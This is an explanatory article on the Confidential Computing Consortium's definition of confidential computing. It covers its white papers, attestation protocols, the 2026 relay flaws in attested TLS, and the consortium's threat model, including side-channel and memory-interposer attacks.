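# The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition of confidential computing and its white papers

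## What does the consortium mean by confidential computing?

Confidential computing is a way of protecting data while a program is processing it. Security specialists describe data as at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it crosses a network, and in use when a program processes it. Organisations commonly encrypt data at rest and in transit. But an ordinary program needs its data in readable form to compute with it, so the data normally stays unencrypted in memory during processing, and whoever controls the machine can read it there.

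The problem is worst in a public cloud, where customers run their programs on someone else's machines. The overview paper *Confidential Computing: Hardware-Based Trusted Execution for Applications and Data* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2022) lists the layers that a cloud customer ordinarily has to trust: the hardware, the firmware of core and peripheral devices, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer) and the provider's orchestration system. A flaw or a dishonest insider at any of these layers can expose the data. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not help, because an attacker can read the data after the program decrypts it. The consortium's examples include the breach at the retailer Target, where malware scraped data from memory.

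The consortium was established in October 2019 as a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open source software. The Linux Foundation's *Confidential Computing Consortium Establishes Formation with Founding Members and Open Governance Structure* (2019) lists seven founding premier members: Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. Baidu, ByteDance, Swisscom, Tencent, VMware and several smaller security firms joined as general members. Members' dues fund the work, a Governing Board runs it, and a Technical Advisory Council handles technical questions. The consortium's stated purpose is to define confidential computing and speed its adoption, and many of the companies behind the definition also sell the products it describes. The consortium says on its website that it hosts open source projects and does not publish standards specifications, so its definition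 is a shared vocabulary that no one is required to follow.

### The white papers and their versions

The overview, now in version 1.3 of November 2022, is for general readers and makes the case for confidential computing through uses such as cloud hosting, payment terminals and data sharing between companies. The consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2020) covers the same subject for engineers and adds a threat model and an explanation of attestation, the process by which one party checks signed evidence about another's hardware and software before trusting it. Version 1.0 of the technical analysis came out on 23 October 2020. Version 1.1 followed in January 2021 with a new title and corrected wording, and version 1.2 in September 2021 with errata. Version 1.3, dated 2 November 2022, added the word "attested" to the definition of confidential computing. The consortium's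 *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) followed a month later and defines terms such as "confidential container" and "confidential virtual machine" that vendors had already begun to use in their marketing.

These are still the current texts, although the consortium plans to replace two of them. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *White Papers & Reports* page still offers version 1.3 of the technical paper. In its May 2026 newsletter, the consortium reported that the council was refreshing that paper ahead of a June conference, and that the terminology paper needed a broader update on topics including graphics processors, smart network cards and environments composed of several devices. The consortium's latest newsletter, *Welcome to the October 2026 Newsletter* (2026), does not mention a new version of either paper. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), an adoption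 guide the consortium published in May, repeats the 2022 definition word for word and refers readers to version 1.3 for the details.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

Version 1.3 of the consortium's technical paper defines confidential computing as "the protection of data in use by performing computation in a ...".

The phrase "data in use" limits the definition to data being processed. Customers still have to encrypt storage and network traffic by other means, and the consortium acknowledges in its terminology paper that sensitive workloads need all three protections.

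A trusted execution environment, or TEE, gives "a level of assurance" of three properties. Data confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot view data in use inside the TEE. Data integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter that data. Code integrity means that they cannot add, remove or alter the code running there. The unauthorised parties may include other applications on the machine, the host operating system, the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. Code integrity is included because someone able to replace the program could make it leak the data or return a false answer. With all three properties, the customer can rely on the result of the computation as well as its secrecy.

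The consortium adds five properties that a TEE may or may not have:

- code confidentiality, which hides the program as well as the data, for instance when an algorithm is a trade secret;
- authenticated launch, a check that blocks unauthorised programs from starting;
- programmability, since some TEEs accept arbitrary code while others support only a limited set of operations or run code that the manufacturer fixed;
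- recoverability, a way back to a trustworthy state after a compromise;
- attestability, the ability to supply signed evidence of the TEE's origin and current state.

This list includes attestability among the additional properties, although the definition has required it since November 2022. The consortium clarifies in the terminology paper that attestability is the only one of these properties strictly necessary for confidential computing.

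The consortium specifies "hardware-based" because an attacker who controls one layer of a computer can get around the protections in every layer above it. A compromised hypervisor, for example, can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine no matter what security software runs inside. The consortium concludes that protection should begin at the lowest layer, the silicon, and depend on as little else as possible. Customers then no longer have to trust the vendors of the operating system, device drivers, platform and peripherals, or the service provider and its administrators. The consortium excludes TEEs whose root of trust (the component whose correct behaviour all other checks assume) consists only of software. It says it also excludes them to reduce reliance on proprietary software.

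Software cannot defend itself against a hostile layer beneath it, but that does not establish whether the chip deserves the trust that the customer withdraws from everyone else. On its website, the Confidential Computing Consortium says that at least two parties must be trusted: whoever is responsible for the code in the TEE and the maker of the TEE hardware. Its overview even describes removing the cloud provider from the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. However, the provider still owns the building and decides who gets near the machines. In the consortium's *Welcome to the November 2025 Newsletter* (2025), the technical council has since acknowledged that its documents may not reflect the provider's continuing place in the TCB for physical security.

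The definition does not require the cloud, a central processor or encryption, though people often associate all three with confidential computing. A TEE can also sit in a company's own server, a network gateway, a sensor or a phone, and trusted processing can take place in a graphics processor or a network card. Encryption is the most common technique, but the chip can also block other programs from certain areas of memory, make those areas impossible to address from outside, or keep other programs off the processor while it holds TEE data. This is broader than the Linux Foundation's 2019 announcement, which described the aim as processing encrypted data in memory without exposing it to the rest of the system.

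### Dividing an application or running it whole

How much code a customer must still trust depends on how the customer uses the TEE. In the overview, the consortium compares two approaches by the size of their TCB, which it treats as roughly the number of lines of code a user must trust.

Developers can divide an application, placing only the sensitive part in the TEE. A key-management program, for example, might keep inside only the routines that handle keys. This keeps the TCB small, so reviewers can closely examine both the code inside and its interfaces with the outside. The approach takes engineering work, because developers have to decide where to divide the program and write or rewrite it accordingly.

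The alternative is to run a whole application in the TEE with little or no change. This takes much less work, but the TCB then includes the entire application and often an operating system. The consortium also warns that an application written before TEEs existed probably won't use attestation or the TEE's protection for secrets unless the deployment software does so for it.

The terminology paper names each type of confidential computing by what runs inside the TEE. A confidential library is code that runs in a TEE and serves an application outside it. Confidential processes and confidential containers are larger units. In a confidential virtual machine, the whole machine image, including the guest operating system, runs inside the TEE. A virtual machine that contains only one protected library is a "VM with a confidential library", and a vendor should not sell it as a confidential VM.

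The market has moved towards protecting whole virtual machines, the largest unit. By May 2026 the Confidential Computing Consortium was describing confidential virtual machines as the most common form of trusted execution environment (TEE). It also said that confidential computing gives no protection against vulnerabilities in the guest operating system, the utilities or the workload inside the boundary. Intel has announced that its coming Diamond Rapids server processors will be the last to support SGX, its older technology for small protected enclaves, and that it will concentrate on TDX, which protects virtual machines. This shift increases the amount of code in the trusted computing base (TCB). According to the consortium's June 2026 newsletter, Nathaniel McCallum of AMD demonstrated a minimal bootloader of about 12,000 lines of code, while OVMF, a firmware package for virtual machines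 that can do the same job, has 3.6 million. The customer's operating system and applications add to that total.

A small TCB is not sufficient either. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) tells application developers that running a workload in a TEE, even with remote attestation, may not meet all of their requirements, and that they also need specific control objectives.

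### Comparison with homomorphic encryption and TPMs

The consortium explains what distinguishes TEEs by comparing them with two of the other techniques that protect data in use. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that stores keys and signs with them but cannot run arbitrary programs. The main rows of the technical paper's comparison are as follows.

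| Property | TPM | Homomorphic encryption | Hardware-based TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data confidentiality | Keys only | Yes | Yes |
| Data integrity | Keys only | Yes, if the code is intact | Yes |
| Code integrity | Yes | No | Yes |
| Programmability | No | Partial ("circuits") | Yes |
| Attestability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Code confidentiality | Yes | No | Yes, sometimes with extra work |

The entries describe typical products, and the consortium cautions that they vary by vendor, model and algorithm. In another table, on scale, ordinary computing handles large amounts of data, while a TEE handles medium amounts at high to medium speed. Homomorphic encryption rates low for both data size and speed, and its ability to combine data from several sources is "very limited".

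The overview gives the example of several hospitals that want to train a machine learning model to detect brain tumours in radiology images but are not allowed to show each other their patients' records. With a TEE, each hospital can check which training program is running, send its images encrypted, and receive the result encrypted. The program works on readable images, but only inside the TEE.

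Homomorphic encryption would keep the images unreadable even to the machine processing them, but the hospitals could not tell from the encryption alone whether the machine had carried out the agreed training. This is what the "No" under code integrity means. The hospitals would also face the limits on data size and speed. A TPM could protect each hospital's keys and sign its files, but it could not train the model or verify that the data it signed was correct.

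The consortium presents the techniques as complementary and notes that combining them usually reduces performance. Its claim that patient data would stay confidential "even in the event of a breach" holds only for a breach of the host around the TEE. A flaw in the training program would be inside the TEE's boundary, where confidential computing offers no protection, according to the consortium's own 2026 guide.

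One cell of the table is also doubtful. It lists homomorphic encryption as providing data integrity, subject to code integrity, but the Confidential Computing Consortium states in the questions and answers on its website that the technique does not directly provide integrity of either the encrypted data or the computation.

### Sardar and Fetzer's objections

The consortium wrote these papers so that vendors would use the same terms and buyers could compare their products fairly. Sardar and Fetzer (2023), in *Confidential computing and related technologies*, examined version 1.2 with that purpose in mind and found the definitions "ambiguous, incomplete and even conflicting". The two Technical University of Dresden computer scientists worry that loose definitions let competing vendors claim the label, give users a false sense of security, and leave regulators unsure what complies with the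 law.

Sardar and Fetzer put their points to the Technical Advisory Council in April 2021. By their account, the council responded rarely, and its responses mostly raised more questions and concerns. The consortium later added the word "attested" to the definition in version 1.3, which meets one of their recommendations. The changelog gives no reason for the addition and lists no other change, so most of their remaining objections carry over to the current text.

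The definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) requires "a level of assurance", but version 1.3 does not state how much is enough, so a weak environment and a strong one can both qualify. A security definition in cryptography normally specifies what counts as a successful attack and how powerful the attacker is, and the definition of a TEE specifies neither. Sardar and Fetzer point out that a hardware security module, a specialised device for guarding keys, also satisfies all three properties in the definition, so the definition does not single out TEEs. They also ask whether "hardware" includes firmware. Version 1.3 states only that a hardware-based TEE uses "hardware-backed techniques", which is circular. Their complaint that nobody had described the "unauthorized entities" has less force against the current version, which lists examples from other applications to people with physical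 access.

The objection about programmability concerns two documents that do not match. In a separate paper on its scope, the consortium ties confidential computing to *programmable* hardware-based TEEs. The definition in the technical paper has no such condition, and programmability is among the optional properties. Since programmable TEEs are only some of all hardware-based TEEs, these are two different definitions. Researchers at Arm, a founding member, had used a third and much wider one. Yet the consortium contrasts "confidential computing" with neighbouring terms that have "multiple competing definitions", and that sentence is still in version 1.3. Sardar and Fetzer reply that homomorphic encryption, at least, has an exact definition. An encryption function E is homomorphic if, for all messages m₁ and m₂,

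E(m₁ ∘ m₂) ← E(m₁) ⋆ E(m₂),

where ∘ and ⋆ are operations on plain and encrypted messages, and the arrow means that one can compute the left side directly from the right side without decrypting anything in between. Nothing in the consortium's papers is as precise as this.

The consortium's treatment of TPMs is harder to defend. Its diagram of related technologies placed TPMs entirely inside the set of TEEs. A TEE must have data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity, but the table lists the two data properties for a TPM as "keys only". Dave Thaler, who then chaired the council, said in a webinar that if a technology lacks a yes on any of the three, "then we don't call it a TEE, we call it something else". The table in version 1.3 has the same entries, and the changelog records no correction to the diagram.

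On a charitable reading, a TPM is a very narrow TEE. The definition refers to data in use *within* the TEE, and keys are the data in use within a TPM. The consortium also allows that a TEE may consist entirely of code fixed at manufacture. But a TPM is also hardware-based and, according to the table, attestable, so using one would then count as confidential computing, even though the table was meant to distinguish the two. Adding the scope paper's programmability condition to the definition would remove this difficulty.

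Sardar and Fetzer's most consequential objection is that the comparison has no threat model, a statement of which attackers each technique is meant to resist. A later chapter of the technical paper contains a threat model for confidential computing, but the consortium does not apply it to the other columns of the table. The table gives both TEEs and homomorphic encryption a plain "Yes" for data confidentiality. The user of a TEE has to trust the processor's manufacturer, firmware that is often proprietary, and at least one of the application, the operating system and the hypervisor. Commercial TEEs also typically exclude from their threat models side channels, which are physical or timing effects, such as power use, from which an attacker can infer secrets. With fully homomorphic encryption, the user need not trust the hardware or its maker, and the machine holds no readable data that could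 leak. A "No" for attestation can also mislead, because homomorphic encryption may not need attestation against an attacker who follows the agreed procedure and only tries to learn from it. The hospitals' choice therefore depends on whether they worry more about the machine's owner and the chip or about speed and the correctness of the training, and the identical entries for confidentiality do not show that difference.

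## Why must the environment be attested?

In November 2022 the consortium added the word "attested" to its definition, which had previously required only "a hardware-based Trusted Execution Environment". The change excludes chips that isolate programs well but give outsiders no way to check, which would have qualified under the earlier wording.

The consortium did not explain the change when it made it. Fernandez (2023), who works at Microsoft, gave the reasons the following April in *Why is Attestation Required for Confidential Computing?*, a post on the consortium's website. According to Fernandez, many members had regarded attestation as an implicit part of confidential computing, but it was so central that it belonged in the formal definition. Fernandez also argues more broadly that suppliers have long promised security and often fallen short, that data breaches keep recurring, and that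 users now want to see the evidence for themselves. Attestation lets them ask whether the TEE's protections are switched on, who supplies the evidence, and whether someone other than the supplier judges it.

Sardar and Fetzer had made a stricter argument in their critique of version 1.2. Without attestation, a remote user cannot tell a genuine platform from a malicious one. Confidential computing is meant to resist attackers that include whoever runs the machine, and against them an unattested TEE gives the user no better guarantee than an ordinary computer. Its isolation may be real, but the user has no grounds for relying on it. Sardar and Fetzer add that ordinary authentication does not solve this problem. A certificate identifies the server's operator, who may be an attacker.

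Fernandez does not mention this critique, and neither the post nor the changelog shows that it prompted the amendment. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also treats remote attestation and the TEE as the two key elements of confidential computing.

### Optional for a TEE, required for confidential computing

The Confidential Computing Consortium's technical paper still lists attestability as optional, while its terminology paper makes it necessary for confidential computing. The two statements are consistent because the technical paper's list describes TEEs in general. A TEE that cannot supply evidence is still a TEE, but computing inside it is not confidential computing.

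A smaller ambiguity remains between "attestability", which is an ability, and "attested", which suggests that somebody has done the checking. A cloud customer can rent a machine that is able to supply evidence and never ask for any. The terminology paper requires only the ability, so this customer is using confidential computing, but by Sardar and Fetzer's argument they are no better protected than on an ordinary server. The terminology paper is also inconsistent. Its definitions of a confidential library, process and virtual machine all require an "attested" TEE, but its definition of a confidential container omits the word.

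### The protocol, from challenge to appraisal

The technical paper describes an attester, the system that supplies evidence about itself, and a verifier, the party that judges the evidence. Sardar and Fetzer object that this leaves out the relying party, which acts on the verifier's judgement, for example by deciding whether to send its data. The relying party is a separate role in the architecture of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols, although one organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

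The Confidential Computing Consortium gives an example protocol with six steps:

1. The verifier and the attester set up a secure channel.
2. The verifier generates a challenge, a fresh value, and sends it to the attester.
3. The attester passes the challenge to its trusted hardware component and requests evidence of its software and data state.
4. The hardware component gathers the evidence and signs it together with the challenge.
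5. The attester returns the signed evidence.
6. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the evidence includes the challenge, and appraises the evidence under a policy, for instance by comparing it with reference values that it regards as trustworthy.

The challenge proves that the evidence is fresh. Without it, a machine that an attacker compromised today could present a report from last month, before the attack. The signature proves where the evidence came from and that nobody altered it on the way. As Fernandez explains, only the hardware root of trust holds the signing key, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then trust the report, provided nobody has physically extracted the key from the chip.

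Neither the challenge nor the signature shows that the machine is in a good state. A chip will sign an accurate report about outdated firmware or a malicious program, and only the appraisal in step 6 can reject that report. A successful appraisal covers only the moment when the hardware generated the evidence. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust relationships in confidential virtual machines, describes remote attestation as a way to verify the *initial* state of a workload and authenticate the hardware beneath it. If an attacker later exploits a flaw in the program, the earlier report will not show this.

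The amount of software running inside the TEE also affects what the evidence identifies. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, attestation authenticates an application when the TEE isolates a single process. When the TEE isolates a virtual machine, attestation authenticates the machine, the virtual firmware that launched it, or both. If the evidence covers only the firmware, the customer needs another way to verify which application is running.

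The consortium requires every attestation protocol to have two security properties, unforgeability and revocation. Unforgeability means that an adversary cannot produce a trusted hardware component's signature on a message the component never signed. Revocation means that verifiers stop accepting signatures from a compromised component's keys, which can only happen after someone has noticed the compromise.

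Some attestation schemes also provide anonymity. Each hardware component has its own key, so an observer who collects signatures could track one chip's activity over time. Direct Anonymous Attestation prevents this with techniques such as group signatures and zero-knowledge proofs. A group signature shows that some member of a group signed, but not which one. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

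### Releasing a disk key

Attestation protects data most directly when a machine must pass it to receive a key. Fernandez illustrates this arrangement, called secure key release, with a computer whose operating system disk is encrypted. A separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to machines that its policy allows.

Suppose version 7 of the processor's firmware fixed a serious flaw, so the policy accepts only version 7 or later. When the machine powers on, its hardware generates evidence and sends it to the key service. If the evidence shows version 6, the key service withholds the key and the disk stays unreadable. This happens even if the cloud provider mistakenly believes it has installed the update, because the evidence comes from the chip. Once the provider installs version 7 and restarts the machine, new evidence shows the new version and the key service releases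 the key.

This example assumes that the faulty firmware reports its own version correctly, but a flaw in the TCB could let an attacker falsify the evidence. The Confidential Computing Consortium's answer is TCB recovery, which restores trust in a TEE after someone finds a repairable flaw. A TCB typically has a fixed part, which nobody can change after manufacture, and a part that the manufacturer can update. The fixed part secures the update, and evidence created afterwards shows that the update took place. The flawed version could not have forged this evidence, so a machine still running version 6 cannot produce evidence that it is running version 7. Recovery relies on the fixed part remaining sound, so this process does not cover a flaw there.

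Someone also has to decide that version 7 is the minimum. Fernandez recommends consulting the hardware manufacturer, which usually maintains the firmware and knows its weaknesses, and the owner of the machine, who could be responsible if data leaks. In a public cloud, the provider controls when the machine receives an update but does not use the environment. The user is responsible for the data and must make sure the firmware complies with their own security policy.

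The evidence is so technical that many users lack the expertise to evaluate it. Fernandez suggests that they use a specialist third party as verifier, but warns that they then need a way to confirm that the verifier's results are genuine. A customer who lets the cloud provider evaluate the evidence has to trust the provider again, which the TEE was meant to make unnecessary.

### Attested TLS and the 2026 findings

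The six-step protocol starts with a secure channel, but the hardware signs only the evidence and the challenge. Nothing in the six steps ties the signed evidence to that channel. A verifier that followed them literally could confirm that a genuine TEE had answered the challenge, but not that the same TEE was at the other end of the connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) states that a valid server identity and valid evidence are not enough if they authenticate different endpoints.

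Attested TLS is meant to meet this requirement. It adds attestation evidence to connections that use TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In its terminology paper, the Confidential Computing Consortium names one such protocol, RA-TLS, as something a supplier may include so that customers can confirm that a connection ends inside a particular TEE.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document for the IETF, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed protocols in which the server supplies its evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a tool that checks whether a mathematical model of a protocol has stated security properties when an attacker interferes. They tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. The bindings used a random value from the client's TLS message, a separate random value for attestation, the server's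 public key, an "early exporter" (a value that TLS derives from the handshake), or combinations of these.

The analysis asks which of the connection's secrets the evidence is tied to. The strongest result would be a tie to the key that encrypts the application's data, since that is the key protecting whatever the client sends. Sardar and colleagues obtained these results:

| Is the evidence tied to... | Four mechanisms without the early exporter | Three mechanisms with the early exporter | The researchers' own proposal |
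|---|---|---|---|
| the secret that both sides first agree on? | No | Yes | Yes |
| the key for handshake messages? | No | No | Yes |
| the key for application data? | No | No | No |

All seven mechanisms failed against relay attacks, in which a client accepts evidence from a different machine and so cannot be sure that it has connected to the server it wanted. The researchers conclude that attestation during the handshake may be unable to reach the strongest level without additional assumptions. Their model covers only connections in which the server authenticates itself. It also starts from a protocol in which the researchers had already repaired a separate weakness. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes that earlier work, which found "diversion" attacks on Intel's RA-TLS and on a draft internet standard.

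The public vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33697*, rates the relay flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. The record covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) also names Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp as affected. According to Sardar, the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively without finding the flaw.

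The consortium's own code had the same weakness. Its special interest group on attestation had adopted a proof-of-concept implementation of attested TLS. According to the timeline from Sardar and colleagues, the project declared it vulnerable to relay attacks on 17 July 2026 and archived it on 22 July. A related draft standard was withdrawn by its authors on 23 July. By September the researchers' list had 14 published entries, though several describe the same flaw in different databases or components from one vendor, and the researchers still considered Meta's system and Contrast vulnerable. A later notice, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), limits the problem in Contrast to versions before 1.16.0, which implies that Edgeless Systems has since fixed it.

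### How much does the flaw matter?

The disagreement is mostly about a condition of the attack on Cocos AI, which works only if the attacker obtains the temporary private key that the server uses for the connection. That key is supposed to stay inside the TEE. In their response, *TLS and TEEs*, the Cocos AI developers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the finding but point out that an attacker would first have to break the TEE's isolation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, a leak of the relevant keys from a well-designed system requires a physical attack. It proposes evidence that the machine belongs to a trustworthy organization whose premises rule out such attacks, and this evidence would also counter relay attacks.

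Sardar and colleagues argue that the flaw matters even without physical access. Attackers can also learn a private key if the software generated it badly, and the signed evidence does not show how the key was made or whether anyone else has it. They cite some AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while signalling success, though they do not claim that this compromised any particular attested TLS product. The Cocos AI developers concede that their protocol's security reduces to the secrecy of one key, and that attestation adds no protection if that key leaks. This dependence is a serious weakness in a mechanism meant to give the client an independent reason for trust, even if exploiting it is hard.

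The researchers also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are less convincing evidence for this. Several published hardware attacks score between 2.5 and 5.9, but the ranking leaves out two others in the comparison, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, because they have no score.

Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, has argued most clearly that the result is not a failure of attestation itself. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the researchers broke a particular protocol construction, while the hardware and remote attestation still work as designed. The evidence in a relay is genuine, but the server produces it before the key for application data exists and so cannot tie the evidence to that key.

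This is right about the chips, but a customer still loses the data if the connection ends at the wrong machine. In its technical paper, the Confidential Computing Consortium counts attacks on attestation protocols among the threats that confidential computing should address, and warns that compromising a TEE's attestation could lead to compromise of the workload or data.

Van Lare recommends attesting each TEE first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and then using that secret to build the connection. This approach, which Anjuna sells, resembles the release of the disk key. The post includes no formal analysis of the scheme. It also doesn't explain how the sender knows that the machine receiving the secret is the one that supplied the evidence, which is the original problem at an earlier stage. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026), a post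 on Google Cloud's community site, focuses instead on protecting the private key.

### The post-handshake remedy

The draft *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving attestation to after the handshake, when all the connection's keys exist. It uses an existing TLS feature that lets a party present further credentials over an open connection, and these would include the attestation evidence. The researchers believe this can tie the evidence to the key for application data, which none of the other mechanisms did. Sardar says the formal analysis of the proposal is still under way.

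The main drawback of attesting after the handshake is that the connection opens before the client has checked anything. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the first application data could flow before attestation finishes. An application would have to hold back its sensitive data until then. Sardar and colleagues answer that the two sides can run attestation as soon as the connection opens, and that most uses need repeated attestation during a connection anyway. They think hybrid designs that attest both during and after the handshake add complexity without improving security.

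Some vendors are acting before a standard is available. Privasys archived its handshake-based versions on 4 September 2026 and moved to post-handshake attestation. The Cocos AI developers planned to adopt the researchers' intermediate proposal first and explore post-handshake attestation later. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* describes another design, TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changing applications or TLS libraries.

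The question is still open at the IETF. In March, Usama and Tiru (2026), who co-wrote the draft proposing the remedy, used slides to ask the responsible working group to consider adopting it. The group's document page, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, still lists the draft as an individual proposal, last revised on 19 September. A competing draft, which keeps attestation in the handshake, was revised a day later. The only document the page lists as adopted by the group covers security goals and use cases.

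## Which attacks does the threat model cover?

In its technical paper, the Confidential Computing Consortium aims to limit what the "owner/operator/pwner" of a platform can reach inside a TEE, enough that trying is not "economically or logically viable" during execution. "Pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has taken over another person's machine. The consortium does not claim that a TEE will resist every attacker.

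The consortium's goal is to make attacks on a TEE uneconomical. Someone who would have to spend a million dollars to steal data worth ten thousand has no economic reason to try, even if the attack would succeed. The consortium accepts that there is no "absolute security" and that its goal depends on assumptions about the attacker. It names nation states and some academic institutions as attackers who may weigh the costs differently. A government may value one person's messages far above any market price, and a university team can publish an attack that no thief would find profitable. The same TEE can therefore meet the goal for one customer and miss it for another whose data is worth more, and it can stop meeting the goal when an attack becomes cheaper.

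The goal applies only to execution, but the consortium says four related areas may also be in scope: attestation, transporting workloads and data to a TEE, storing a TEE's data outside it, and migrating workloads between TEEs.

### In-scope and excluded attacks

The technical paper sorts attacks into five classes that confidential computing should address and three that it generally does not.

| Class | Position | Example |
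|---|---|---|
| Software | In scope | A malicious hypervisor, operating system or BIOS |
| Protocol | In scope | Subverting attestation or the delivery of a workload |
| Cryptographic | In scope | A mathematical advance or a quantum computer that breaks a cipher |
| Basic physical | In scope | Cold extraction of data from memory chips, monitoring the memory bus, plugging an attack device into a USB-C port |
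| Basic supply-chain | In scope | Adding a debugging port to a component |
| Sophisticated physical | Excluded | Scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope |
| Upstream hardware supply-chain | Excluded | Tampering with a processor, or with its keys, during manufacture |
| Availability | Excluded | A denial-of-service attack |

Attacks that the threat model covers can still succeed. *StackWarp* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Zen processors that completely breaks the integrity of a protected virtual machine by changing the stack pointer inside it, which tracks where a program keeps its working data. The relay attacks on attested TLS are protocol attacks and don't need physical access either.

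For cryptographic attacks, the consortium recommends designs that allow a broken cipher to be replaced. Replacing it is possible in software and firmware but generally impractical in hardware. A customer could run quantum-resistant encryption inside a TEE that is not itself quantum-resistant, but the consortium wants qualified people to examine each case before anyone relies on that protection.

The supply-chain exclusion follows from the design, since a TEE cannot defend itself against a flaw built into the processor. The availability exclusion is just as hard to avoid, because whoever runs a machine can switch it off. AMD (2020) notes in its white paper on SEV-SNP, the technology behind its confidential virtual machines, that a malicious hypervisor can always prevent a guest from running.

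The consortium also acknowledges "grey areas" that some vendors include in their threat models and others leave out, particularly integrity, rollback and replay. In a replay attack, an attacker copies a piece of encrypted memory and later puts the old copy back. Even if the attacker never learns what the memory contains, a program could then act on an account balance from an hour ago. In a rollback attack, an attacker reinstalls an older firmware version with known flaws.

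Protection against replay can differ even among one vendor's products. AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop a hostile hypervisor from replaying memory, by allowing only the owner of a memory page to write to it. For the two earlier versions, SEV and SEV-ES, AMD assumed the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable". A buyer who knows only that a product provides confidential computing therefore cannot tell whether it resists replay.

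### The side-channel example

The consortium's goal also depends on the machine's owner having no exploitable side channel, an assumption that is in neither list. The technical paper illustrates the danger with elliptic curve cryptography, in which a program multiplies a point P on a curve by a secret number n to get another point, Q. P and Q can be public because computing n from them is intractable.

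One way to calculate Q is the double-and-add method. The program reads n in binary, one bit at a time. For every bit it doubles its running total, and if the bit is 1 it also adds P. Take n = 13, which is 1101 in binary, and start from zero:

| Bit | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Double, add | P |
| 1 | Double, add | 3P |
| 0 | Double | 6P |
| 1 | Double, add | 13P |

The TEE hides all of these values. But if the processor draws a different amount of power for an addition than for a doubling, someone measuring the power supply can see the sequence double-add, double-add, double, double-add. Each double-add is a 1 and the double on its own is a 0, so they can read the bits 1101.

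Timing reveals less, because it indicates only how many 1s and 0s there are. A 1 takes longer to process than a 0, so the total time depends on the number of each. An attacker who knows that n has four bits, of which three are 1s, can narrow eight possible values to 11, 13 and 14, and then guess among them. The consortium notes that attackers can carry out some timing attacks with software alone, without access to the hardware.

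The remedy in this example is to perform a dummy addition for each 0 bit and discard the result. All four bits then produce a double-add, with the same power use and duration.

Only the person who writes the multiplication routine can make that change, so the consortium divides responsibility for side channels among TEE vendors, third-party vendors and application developers. Some leaks come from the application or its libraries, which the chip maker does not write. Others come from the processor itself, for instance the way it caches data, and a developer can at best work around them. Development tools can help by generating safer code.

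AMD's white paper similarly leaves side channels in the processor's data structures to careful programming. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, object that most deployments leave such channels out of their threat models and pass the burden to developers, who lack practical tools to measure the leakage. In their tests of Intel's TDX, an attack on language models recovered users' prompts from a single record of memory accesses. Sharing responsibility makes sense for a multiplication routine that one specialist can rewrite, but it makes much less sense for a hospital that chose a confidential virtual machine so that it could move an existing application without rewriting it.

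### The memory-interposer attacks of 2025

The consortium counts "bus and cache monitoring" among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address. The memory bus carries data between the processor and the memory modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on it, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot, so somebody has to open the server to install it.

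Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020) that an attacker who watched the bus could learn which memory addresses a protected program used. The later attacks obtained much more information with cheaper equipment.

WireTap worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon server processors, which use the older DDR4 memory. Its read-only device let the researchers infer some of the data in SGX's encrypted memory. Hacken's *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* describes both attacks as simple and low-cost.

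Battering RAM interferes with memory as well as reading it. KU Leuven, whose researchers led the work, says the attack used a device costing less than 50 euros and, with limited physical access to the motherboard, extracted sensitive information from protected servers. It affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Both companies had responded to BadRAM, an attack the same team published in 2024, with software fixes, but SecurityWeek reported that Battering RAM got past them.

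*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. It put the cost of the attack at under $1,000, using second-hand equipment within the reach of hobbyists. Earlier work had estimated about $170,000. The attacker must also control the operating system, which a server's operator already does. The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, and Intel's notice also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6.

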